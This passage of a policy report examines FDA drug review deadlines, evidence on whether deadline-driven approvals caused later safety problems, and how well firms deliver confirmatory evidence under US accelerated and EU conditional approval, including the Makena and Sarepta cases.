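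Analysts disagree about how much the overall record suffered. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11 percent of its decision dates in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. But Endpoints News examined all 53 novel drugs the agency approved that year and found reviewers had met nearly all their commitments. Only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted them for review, and the agency had extended both reviews to assess new information (The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*).

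Both findings can be correct. Endpoints counted only drugs that won approval, so it left out companies that were still waiting when the year ended. RBC's figure covers a single quarter, and its 11 percent miss rate is just above the 10 percent that the goals letter allows. Together, the findings suggest that reviewers met most deadlines despite a severe loss of staff, at least in the first year, but they don't show what the reviewers gave up to do so.

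By November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Its commissioner, Makary, had resigned earlier that year, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Sara Brenner then became the second acting commissioner since May, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

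Before his departure, Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot program that offered selected drugs a much faster review than the goals letter does. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the FDA has since quietly shelved it. The ordinary review timelines, which rest on the negotiated goals letter and a law that Congress renews, survived the change of leadership. The goals letter also allows a faster review, but more cautiously. Reviewers can plan to decide on an important drug at least a month early, but they return to the normal priority schedule if they find significant deficiencies.

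### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on September 30, 2027. The agency published a proposed letter for the following five years in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027. The proposal keeps the existing review timelines, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026).

The proposal would, however, let the agency extend a review deadline once, by three months, while a company responds to problems that inspectors found at its factory, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains. Companies may welcome this, because the alternative is often a refusal and another review cycle. The change would also make the FDA's record harder to compare with earlier years, since an extended review can count as on time.

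The proposal would reduce the program's base revenue by about $48 million, mostly because the FDA expects to save on administration, and set money aside to restaff the program to its 2025 level. Companies would pay half the usual application fee if they had run at least one early-stage trial in the United States. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first user fee deal in thirty years to get shorter and cheaper and include less hiring. These cuts might be reasonable if the savings are real, but otherwise the agency will have promised the same review times with too few reviewers to meet them.

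Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress does not act in time, the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees that pay many of its drug reviewers.

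## Did drug review deadlines make approvals less safe?

In several studies, drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines caused those problems. Reviewers may have rushed to finish on time, or the drugs that took them until the last weeks to review may have been riskier from the start.

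Whether faster review in general harms patients is a separate question. An agency could halve its average review time by hiring more staff, without rushing anyone. It could also work at its old pace for most of each review and then rush to meet the deadline. A study of average review times could miss that final rush. A study of last-minute approvals doesn't measure how much patients gained by getting drugs sooner.

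### Approvals bunch before the deadline

The FDA's goals give it full credit for a decision on the last permitted day and none for a decision the day after. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) therefore predicted that approvals would pile up just before the deadline. In the eleventh month of a twelve-month clock, reviewers have a strong reason to finish within the next two months. In the thirteenth month they have much less reason to hurry, because the application can no longer count toward the goal. The agency also gets no extra credit for a three-month review or for shortening a two-year one.

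*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimates how likely the agency was to approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of review, allowing for staff numbers and for which large company had applied. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was 17.5 times the baseline, compared with 2.1 times in the fourth month and 1.5 times in the eighth.

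Standard drugs are a better test because their deadline changed from twelve months to ten after 1997. The table shows the estimated approval rate in each month as a multiple of the baseline.

| Month of review | Twelve-month deadline | Ten-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak moved too. A general increase in speed would probably not have produced a peak in the month of each deadline, so this is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when reviewers acted. The fall after the tenth month is less certain, since it could be due to chance.

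Approvals rose again about three months after each deadline, including in the ninth month for priority drugs. These smaller peaks may come from reviews that the agency had extended by three months.

The researchers studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, because they could not get consistent data on the others. Their results therefore cannot show how often reviewers with doubts met the deadline by refusing a drug.

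### Later safety problems

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first widely noticed safety comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons more often than drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs also more often received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and companies more often stopped selling them in one of their forms, such as a particular strength of tablet.

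The FDA disputed the data almost immediately. Its own database had different approval times, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the agency, said that "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready." Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, called the study a "wake-up call." The agency could not reproduce the researchers' numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the differences were more than small, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, raised their objections in the same journal later that year.

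When safety withdrawals are rare, a disagreement over a few dates can greatly change a study's result. In an invented example, a study has 150 near-deadline drugs, of which 8 leave the market for safety reasons, and 187 other drugs, of which 2 do. The odds of withdrawal are 5.2 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. If the FDA shows that one of the 8 belongs in the other group, the ratio drops to 3.0.

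In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison over a longer period, using 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its year of submission, how many drugs for the disease already existed and how many approvals the company had won before. The table gives both articles' odds ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. The 2012 intervals are calculated from the article's standard errors. A ratio of 1 means near-deadline drugs did no worse than others.

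| Later event | 2008 article | 2012 article |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The findings on withdrawals and black-box warnings held, but the one on discontinued forms did not, since its interval now includes 1. Discontinuation is weaker evidence of a safety problem anyway, because companies often drop a form of a drug when few doctors prescribe it. The 2012 article also found that near-deadline drugs had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts as the comparison drugs. These alerts are letters and press releases that warn of newly found dangers.

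The intervals are too wide to establish how large the difference is. The withdrawal data are compatible with odds 50 percent higher or more than thirty times higher. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* also points out that withdrawals are rare and that things other than a drug's safety can influence them. Black-box warnings are more common and probably a better measure. An agency that tested a few dozen AI models a year would face the same difficulty, and might need a decade or more of records to detect even a large effect of its deadlines.

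If deadlines do cause harm, they probably do so by rushing the last steps of a review, when reviewers usually settle the label, including the dose and the warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency was less likely to consult an outside advisory committee about a drug once deadlines applied. Their evidence that it consulted even less on near-deadline drugs was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

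### Were the late drugs harder cases?

Reviewers probably finish easy applications early and spend longer on troubling ones, which alone could make near-deadline drugs look worse. For example, there might be 100 simple drugs, each with a 2 percent chance of a later black-box warning, and 100 difficult ones, each with a 10 percent chance. If the agency approved 80 of the simple drugs and 30 of the difficult ones early, and the rest just before the deadline, about 4 percent of the early group would later get a warning, compared with 8 percent of the near-deadline group. This difference would appear even if reviewers didn't rush and the deadline caused no harm.

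Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs that the FDA approved at other times. None of their many checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. But they could match only on what they could measure, so they would not know if a reviewer had spent two extra months on a drug because a few trial patients had unusual liver test results.

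Their better reply is that if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs that missed the deadline should do worst of all, since they took the longest. In the 2007 paper, near-deadline drugs had a substantially different record from drugs approved after the deadline and from those approved very early. Rushing explains this more easily, because reviewers who have already missed the date can take their time. Still, a drug that misses its first deadline has often gone back to the company for more data or a better label. Its good record may therefore come from that extra work, which the company might have had to do even without a deadline.

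More recent research, however, links long reviews to earlier safety actions. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, covers 560 new drugs. The FDA later took safety action, such as adding a boxed warning, on 130 of them over a median follow-up of about twelve years. Drugs whose reviews lasted more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about a sixth of the time that others did, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. Reviews that long exceed even the standard deadline, so in most of these cases the FDA missed its deadline or the drug went through more than one round of review. The result fits the idea that reviewers spend longest on the riskiest drugs, and it shows that extra time does not guarantee a safe drug.

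Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new drugs approved from 2001 through 2010. Nearly a third had a safety event over a median follow-up of about twelve years, with 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications in total (Healio, 2017). The roughly 24 percent approved near their review deadlines had events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had events at less than half the rate of the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that speed alone is dangerous, though much of the difference is probably because drugs that were easier to assess got quicker reviews.

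The 24 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's response in 2008, when Throckmorton said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The two claims may use different definitions of "near," or differ on whether the clock restarts when a company resubmits a refused drug. These choices affect every study of this kind. If nearly all ordinary approvals came at the deadline, the comparison group would consist of unusually easy drugs and unusually troubled ones.

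FDA staff offered a different account. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) looked for information available during a review that would predict safety problems after approval. Priority review and a boxed warning at approval both predicted them. Drugs approved with a boxed warning were nearly four times as likely to get another later, RAPS reported. Other easily measured information generally did not predict problems. The researchers concluded that reviewers apparently could not have foreseen these problems with the data they had.

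If that is right, reviewers would have caught few of them with more time before the deadline. But the inference is only partly convincing, because a careful reader of an application might notice problems that easily counted facts, such as the size of a trial, don't predict. The researchers also worked for the agency whose reviews they were judging, and two of them, Lanthier and Nardinelli, had written to the journal to dispute the 2008 article. The researchers' point about priority drugs is more convincing, since patients with a serious disease may reasonably accept a riskier drug.

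Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, was more critical of the same kind of drug. He described research showing that the boxed warnings and contraindications of expedited drugs changed more often after approval than those of other drugs. Fewer than 5 percent of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk. He argued that doctors had therefore started prescribing some of these drugs on mistaken assumptions, and he asked whether reviewers had missed problems because they were rushed. But most expedited drugs also had the six-month priority review, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a short deadline from the greater risk of novel drugs for serious diseases.

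### Did shorter reviews do harm overall?

Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was the same before and after the user fee act. Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Because times had already been dropping, Berndt and colleagues attributed only about two-thirds of the fall to the act. Their evidence on safety is weaker, because each period had only a handful of withdrawals and a real increase could have gone undetected.

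In *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, Grabowski and Wang (2008) studied 293 drugs from 1992 through 2002 using the reports of harmful reactions that doctors and others send to the FDA. They counted the serious reactions reported in each drug's launch year and the two years after, and adjusted for sales, drug type, and patients' age and sex. They found no link between the length of the review and the number of serious reactions.

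In the one exception among their tests, each year cut from a review was associated with 1.2 more reports of deaths per drug per year. Grabowski and Wang suspected that a few unusual drugs produced this link, because it disappeared when they gave less weight to extreme review times. Novelty was associated with much larger differences in reports than review speed was. The average in their data was 60 serious reports per drug per year. Priority drugs had about 57 more than comparable standard drugs, and biological drugs, which come from living cells or organisms, had about 75 more than chemical ones.

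Grabowski and Wang also found that a drug launched in the United States twelve months after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched in the United States first, presumably because American reviewers and doctors had learned from patients elsewhere. Faster American reviews shorten that wait, so they could cause some harm by reducing what is learned from foreign patients before the American launch. Grabowski and Wang held the wait constant, so their estimate of the effect of a shorter review leaves out any such harm. But they also did not find a general rise in reactions among drugs submitted under the user fee act, which suggests that any harm from losing foreign experience was modest or that the larger review staff made up for it.

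Grabowski and Wang described contrary evidence from Olson, who had found that shorter reviews between 1990 and 1995 were associated with a higher number of serious reactions. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarizes a later study with a similar finding, in which the reactions included hospitalizations and deaths. The summary comes from AHRQ, the federal agency that funds research on health care quality, which cautioned that doctors and regulators must weigh this risk against a drug's benefits. The research on average review speed therefore conflicts, perhaps partly because reaction reports are a poor measure of safety. Doctors report only some reactions, and they may be more likely to report reactions to a new kind of drug.

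These studies measure the length of review, so none of them contradicts the findings about deadlines. A standard drug approved on the last day of the tenth month and one approved two weeks later had reviews of almost the same length. If reviewers rushed the first to meet the deadline and took care over the second, a study of review length would miss the difference.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user fee acts was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life to patients. Their upper limit for the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, less than half the lowest estimate of the benefit. They based that limit on drugs that companies submitted under the acts and that later left the market for safety reasons.

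The comparison depends heavily on what counts as harm. The upper limit omits injuries from drugs that stay on the market with the wrong dose or a missing warning, which can harm patients for years. Rushed reviewers also seem most likely to make mistakes on the label. The estimate supports the decision to speed up reviews more than it supports any particular deadline, since the agency might have achieved most of the gain with more staff and a looser target.

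Even removing review does not always cause harm. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where makers faced greater legal liability. He suggests that safety standards and the threat of lawsuits after launch partly replaced review. These were established types of device, so the result may not carry over to new drugs or to AI models with unprecedented abilities.

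### Rushing without a deadline

Regulators also hurry to finish reviews before dates that are not official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, when about 8 percent would be expected if approvals were spread evenly. American approvals were about 45 percent more frequent in the last ten days of a month than in an earlier ten-day stretch. They also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in Asia rose in the week before the Lunar New Year.

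Review deadlines cannot explain this pattern. None of these agencies has a formal December output target, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials try to finish pending work before a natural break. Approvals make an agency look productive, and the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, so officials finishing a review have more reason to approve the drug than to refuse it.

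In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is statistically significant, but the American one is only marginally so. December drugs also had about 10 percent more reports for every nine percentage points added to December's share of the year's approvals.

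This design deals with the problem of harder cases better than the deadline studies do, because a drug's difficulty is an obvious reason for its review to take ten months but not for it to last until December. December drugs were no more novel than others, and allowing for market size and priority status did not change the American results. Companies also did not seem to time their weakest applications for a hurried December review. American drugs due for a decision in December, counting forward from the application date, had no more adverse reports than the rest, while those actually approved in December had more.

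Cohen and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the extra deaths. They multiplied 77 December drugs a year by an average of 1,200 reports per drug, counted 20 percent of the result as extra reports, and assumed that 7.6 percent of those were deaths, as in the American data. This gave about 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, and other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. The estimate is shaky because someone who reports a death only suspects that the drug caused it, and the researchers could not see how many patients the same drugs had helped. They acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, hurried approvals could do some good overall.

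Carpenter and colleagues had been more cautious with similar data. They linked each safety withdrawal to almost 30,000 additional reports of adverse events involving a death, but declined to attribute any particular number of deaths to the deadlines.

Even if regulators are too cautious, they have little reason to relax their standards only for drugs that happen to be ready before a holiday. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or holding December approvals for a second review in January. Either would slightly delay some good drugs. Abolishing review deadlines would probably not end the rush, since officials hurried just as visibly before dates that carried no penalty.

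## Do firms deliver the evidence they promise under conditional approval?

When reviewers still have doubts about a drug, they can grant a conditional approval, which lets the firm sell the drug now in return for evidence later. Regulators in the United States and Europe have done this hundreds of times, often for cancer drugs. Most firms with cancer drugs approved this way in the United States eventually supplied the evidence, but some took years longer than they had agreed.

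Kydland and Prescott worried about governments that make a promise and later lose their reason to keep it. Under conditional approval, the firm is in that position. Before approval, it will readily promise a confirmatory study, the later trial that must show whether the drug helps patients. After approval, it is already earning money from the drug, and a bad result could end the sales. Unlike in an ordinary review, the drug also stays on sale while everyone waits for the evidence, so patients bear more of the burden of delay.

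### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA created its version, accelerated approval, in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. A drug must treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The firm can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit.

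For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumors shrink. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined the main trials behind 133 such approvals. Tumor response was the main outcome in 112 of them. The median trial had 130 patients, and about two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group.

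The firm and the FDA agree on a schedule for the confirmatory study. If the study shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it does not, the agency usually asks the firm to withdraw the drug, and most firms agree. A firm that refuses has a right to a hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the process. The FDA's drug center notifies the firm, which has 15 days to request the hearing and another 30 to submit its data. Outside advisers attend and vote, and then the agency's leaders decide. By law, the FDA "may" withdraw the approval but does not have to, even after a clear failure.

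Congress gave the FDA more power in December 2022, after the agency had approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on a surrogate endpoint even though its advisers had voted against regular approval. The FDA must now set the conditions of the confirmatory study before it approves a drug, and can require the study to be under way by then, according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025). Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

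Firms must now report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a review by Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) for ICER, an institute that assesses the value of drugs. Under FDA guidance, a study counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the firm can show progress, and patients have begun to enroll. The label must also describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefits.

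### Conditional marketing authorization in Europe

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorizations since 2006. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug and the European Commission makes the decision. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements for authorization. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, the firm must be likely to supply full data later, the drug must address an unmet medical need, and the value of having it immediately must exceed the risk of acting on incomplete data.

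Regulators then give the firm "specific obligations," usually trials, with deadlines. The EMA publishes these obligations for each drug, and the authorization must be renewed every year until the data confirm the drug's effect, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. An American approval, by contrast, continues until the FDA withdraws it.

Europe has used conditional approval more often in recent years. It had granted 89 conditional authorizations by the end of 2023, almost half of them in the last four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. The FDA's drug center had granted 333 accelerated approvals by the end of June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

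### How many approvals did firms confirm?

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 approvals from 1992 through 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and for four the delay ranged from more than five years to nearly twelve. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

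The count leaves out firms that finished late, so it understates how often firms missed their deadlines. But a missed deadline is not always the firm's fault, since a trial can slow down when too few patients volunteer.

The table compares this group with two newer groups of cancer drugs. The first row combines the inspector general's figures with an estimate that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. The American cancer figures come from Tibau and colleagues, and the European ones from Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*.

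| Approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all drugs, 1992–2021 | About 50% | 13% | 37% |
| US, 167 cancer uses, 1992–2022, as of August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| EU, 26 cancer drugs, 2017–2022, as of March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

Among accelerated approvals of cancer drugs in the United States, conversion to regular approval took a median of 3.1 years, and withdrawal came after a median of 3.8 years. By August 2026, the FDA listed 125 cancer uses with a confirmed benefit and 56 still awaiting confirmation, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

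A firm that runs the promised trial and gets a bad result has kept its promise, even if the approval is then withdrawn. Of the 31 American cancer withdrawals, Tibau and colleagues attribute 12 to a lack of benefit, 10 to concerns about safety or effectiveness, and 9 to missing confirmatory data. The 9 withdrawals for missing data come closest to broken promises. They make up only about 5 percent of the 167 approvals, though some of the 34 unresolved cases may join them.

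Conversion to regular approval can rest on weak evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved because they delayed tumor growth. A third of those that later received regular approval had not been shown to help patients live longer or improve their quality of life. A researcher told RAPS that once the FDA converts an approval, it cannot ask for another trial, and the firm has little incentive to run one that might fail.

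European firms look slower, but their drugs are newer and their deadlines are long. In a third of cases, regulators had allowed more than five years for the last obligation. The individual due dates listed by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues give a fairer picture. Of the 14 drugs still under conditional authorization in March 2025, only four had passed the last date that regulators set at approval. One of them, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, was three years past it. Of the ten that had converted, four did so before their last due date and six did so about seven to fifteen months after it. Regulators probably spent some of that time assessing the data, so we can't tell from these dates how many firms were late.

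A regulator could reasonably treat a slow confirmatory trial as a warning that a drug may offer less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 American cancer approvals that had converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. Larger benefits show up faster in a trial, and a firm that expects good results has more reason to hurry.

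### Makena

Makena shows how hard it can be to withdraw an approval. The drug is a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have previously given birth too early. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports that in a trial of 463 such women, 36.3 percent of those given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 percent of those given a placebo. Researchers had not designed the trial to test whether the babies were healthier. The FDA decided that fewer early births made healthier babies reasonably likely, and approved Makena in February 2011 on condition that its maker complete a larger trial.

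The larger trial, PROLONG, ran from 2009 to 2018, according to MDedge. MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial* reports that it finished 64 months behind schedule. American doctors had made the drug part of standard care, so few of their patients would accept a chance of getting a placebo. Only 22 percent of the women in the trial were American, and 61 percent were from Russia and Ukraine.

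The two groups, about 1,700 women in total, had almost identical results. Of the women who took Makena, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those on placebo, according to the company's announcement in Pipeline Review. The share of babies who died or had serious complications was 5.4 percent with Makena and 5.2 percent with placebo.

In October 2019, an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the approval, as *A chronicle of the 17-alpha hydroxyprogesterone caproate story* recounts. But five of the six practicing obstetricians on the committee voted to keep the drug, and two leading obstetric societies soon reaffirmed it as standard care (MDedge (2020)). The FDA's drug center did not formally propose withdrawal until October 2020.

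The company requested a hearing nine days later and had submitted its data by early December. The FDA took until August 2021 to grant the request and until October 2022 to hold the hearing, and Makena stayed on sale throughout. Before the hearing, the acting commissioner stepped aside because of her earlier involvement, officials and the company argued over documents, and Witten, who presided, had to recruit advisers with the right expertise.

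At the hearing, Makena's owner, Covis, conceded that PROLONG had not confirmed the benefit, and the advisers agreed by 15 votes to 0. They also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that it prevented early births. Covis argued that the women in PROLONG had been at lower risk than those in the original trial. It wanted to keep selling the drug to a high-risk group while it ran a new trial, but its analysis of that group relied on only 87 of PROLONG's 1,708 women.

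Covis also said that a new trial would be easier with Makena on the market, but most advisers thought the opposite. The patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, "I would find a way to get it" instead of joining a trial. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping it on the market, and Witten recommended withdrawing it.

The FDA withdrew Makena and its eight generic versions on April 6, 2023 (FDA (2023)). In the announcement, Commissioner Robert Califf said that a drug without a favorable balance of benefits and risks should not have FDA approval. The withdrawal came 30 months after the agency proposed it and more than twelve years after the original approval. The faster procedure that Congress had just passed did not apply to cases already under way.

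The company's right to a hearing explains only part of the delay. The company used about two of the 30 months to request the hearing and send its data, and the FDA took most of the rest to prepare and decide. A deadline for the agency could have shortened the wait without removing the company's right to a hearing. Not all patients had to wait for the FDA, since Covis said use of the drug had fallen 45 percent after researchers published PROLONG.

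### A European refusal to renew

The EU's yearly renewals can make it easier to end an approval. The European Commission conditionally authorized Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in August 2020. In September 2023, the EMA recommended against renewing the authorization, according to Sharma (2023) in *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod*. The authorization ended that December, before Blenrep's last obligation was due in July 2024.

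Regulators can also act between renewals. When a trial did not confirm the benefits of Novartis's sickle cell drug Adakveo, the EMA recommended revoking its authorization because the firm had not met one of its specific obligations, Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Revoking EU Approval For Novartis's Sickle Cell Disease Drug* reports. Such cases are too few to show that Europe is generally quicker. Only two of the 26 European cancer drugs had lost their authorization by March 2025, one of them at the company's request.

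### Why do the studies run late?

Weak enforcement is one common explanation. In 2022 Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Califf that the FDA had "shied away from using its authority" over late trials, and Califf acknowledged the problem, according to Michigan Public (2022). Before the reform, the agency's main threat was to withdraw approval, a slow and contested process that firms could reasonably doubt it would attempt.

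The FDA has since withdrawn many more approvals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since 2021. But the rise began before Congress acted. Half of the withdrawals in the inspector general's 2022 report had happened since January 2021. The FDA's cancer office had started a public effort in 2021 to track unconfirmed approvals, and most firms gave up such approvals when the agency asked. The agency's greater willingness to use its old powers therefore explains the early increase better than the new law does.

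Congress's faster procedure may still have helped in disputed cases. Only three firms have formally contested a withdrawal. The process took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin and 30 for Makena, both under the old rules, and 7 for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug, under the new ones. One case is weak evidence, and Pepaxto was an easier case because its confirmatory trial had found higher mortality, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA has also ended the approval of an antimicrobial drug whose studies were more than a decade overdue (Pink Sheet's *The Long And Short Of Accelerated Approval Accountability In US*).

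Difficulty recruiting patients is a better explanation for cases like Makena. When a cancer drug's confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, conversion took an average of three years, compared with 4.9 years when the trial began afterward, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. For drugs that the FDA withdrew, the median wait was 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 without one. Some of this difference is expected, since a trial that starts sooner will usually finish sooner. Still, the figures support the requirement Congress allowed the FDA to impose.

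Makena would probably have met that requirement, because PROLONG had started two years before approval. But a trial that has barely begun to enroll can still lose its volunteers once the drug goes on sale. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* gives full enrollment as an example of what "under way" should mean, which would address this problem more directly.

Full enrollment can be unrealistic for a rare disease or a small company. Elamipretide, the drug whose decision date the FDA missed in 2025, treats Barth syndrome, which fewer than 150 living Americans have. Its maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug conditionally that September and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Experts at a National Academies meeting said the FDA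 should explain such exceptions publicly (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*), which would let other firms see when to expect one.

Some trials are slow because the disease progresses slowly. Firms and the FDA reached final decisions on HIV drugs faster than on cancer drugs, and on cancer drugs faster than on drugs for other diseases, according to *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*.

Regulators have remained reluctant to withdraw drugs since the reform. In one study of four cancer uses, the wait between the announcement of a failed trial and withdrawal ranged from 1 to 47 months (Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025)). Those cases may predate the new law, but the Ocaliva case came after it. In 2024 the drug's confirmatory trial failed to show that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, and the FDA refused to grant full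 approval. The agency let the company keep selling the drug while it considered more data, and asked for a withdrawal only in 2025, after finding further safety problems.

The FDA has been even more lenient with Sarepta, which makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51, which raised a muscle protein to less than 1 percent of its normal level, although key staff thought it would probably need to reach at least 10 percent to help. Sarepta missed its deadline for the confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

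Sarepta did complete a trial of Elevidys, its gene therapy. Treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for those on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless granted regular approval for children who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on other measures. It granted conditional approval for children who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency told Sarepta to stop shipping the therapy, but when families protested, it allowed shipments to resume for children who could walk. In January 2026, it removed the approval for children who could not, according to IntuitionLabs.

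It is too early to say whether the 2022 law has made studies more punctual, because the large groups of cancer drugs that researchers have followed include almost no approvals from after it took effect. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the year of approval, the recent average leaves out slow studies that have yet to finish.

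Firms can also avoid promising further evidence if the FDA accepts a surrogate for regular approval. Shkabari and colleagues studied 385 American cancer approvals from 2006 through 2025 and found that only a little over a quarter were accelerated, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. In recent years, most approvals based on a surrogate were regular ones, which carry no duty to confirm the benefit. The study shows that enforcing conditional approvals more firmly would not reach most cancer drugs with uncertain benefits, though it does not show that stricter rules caused this pattern.

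### The case for approving early

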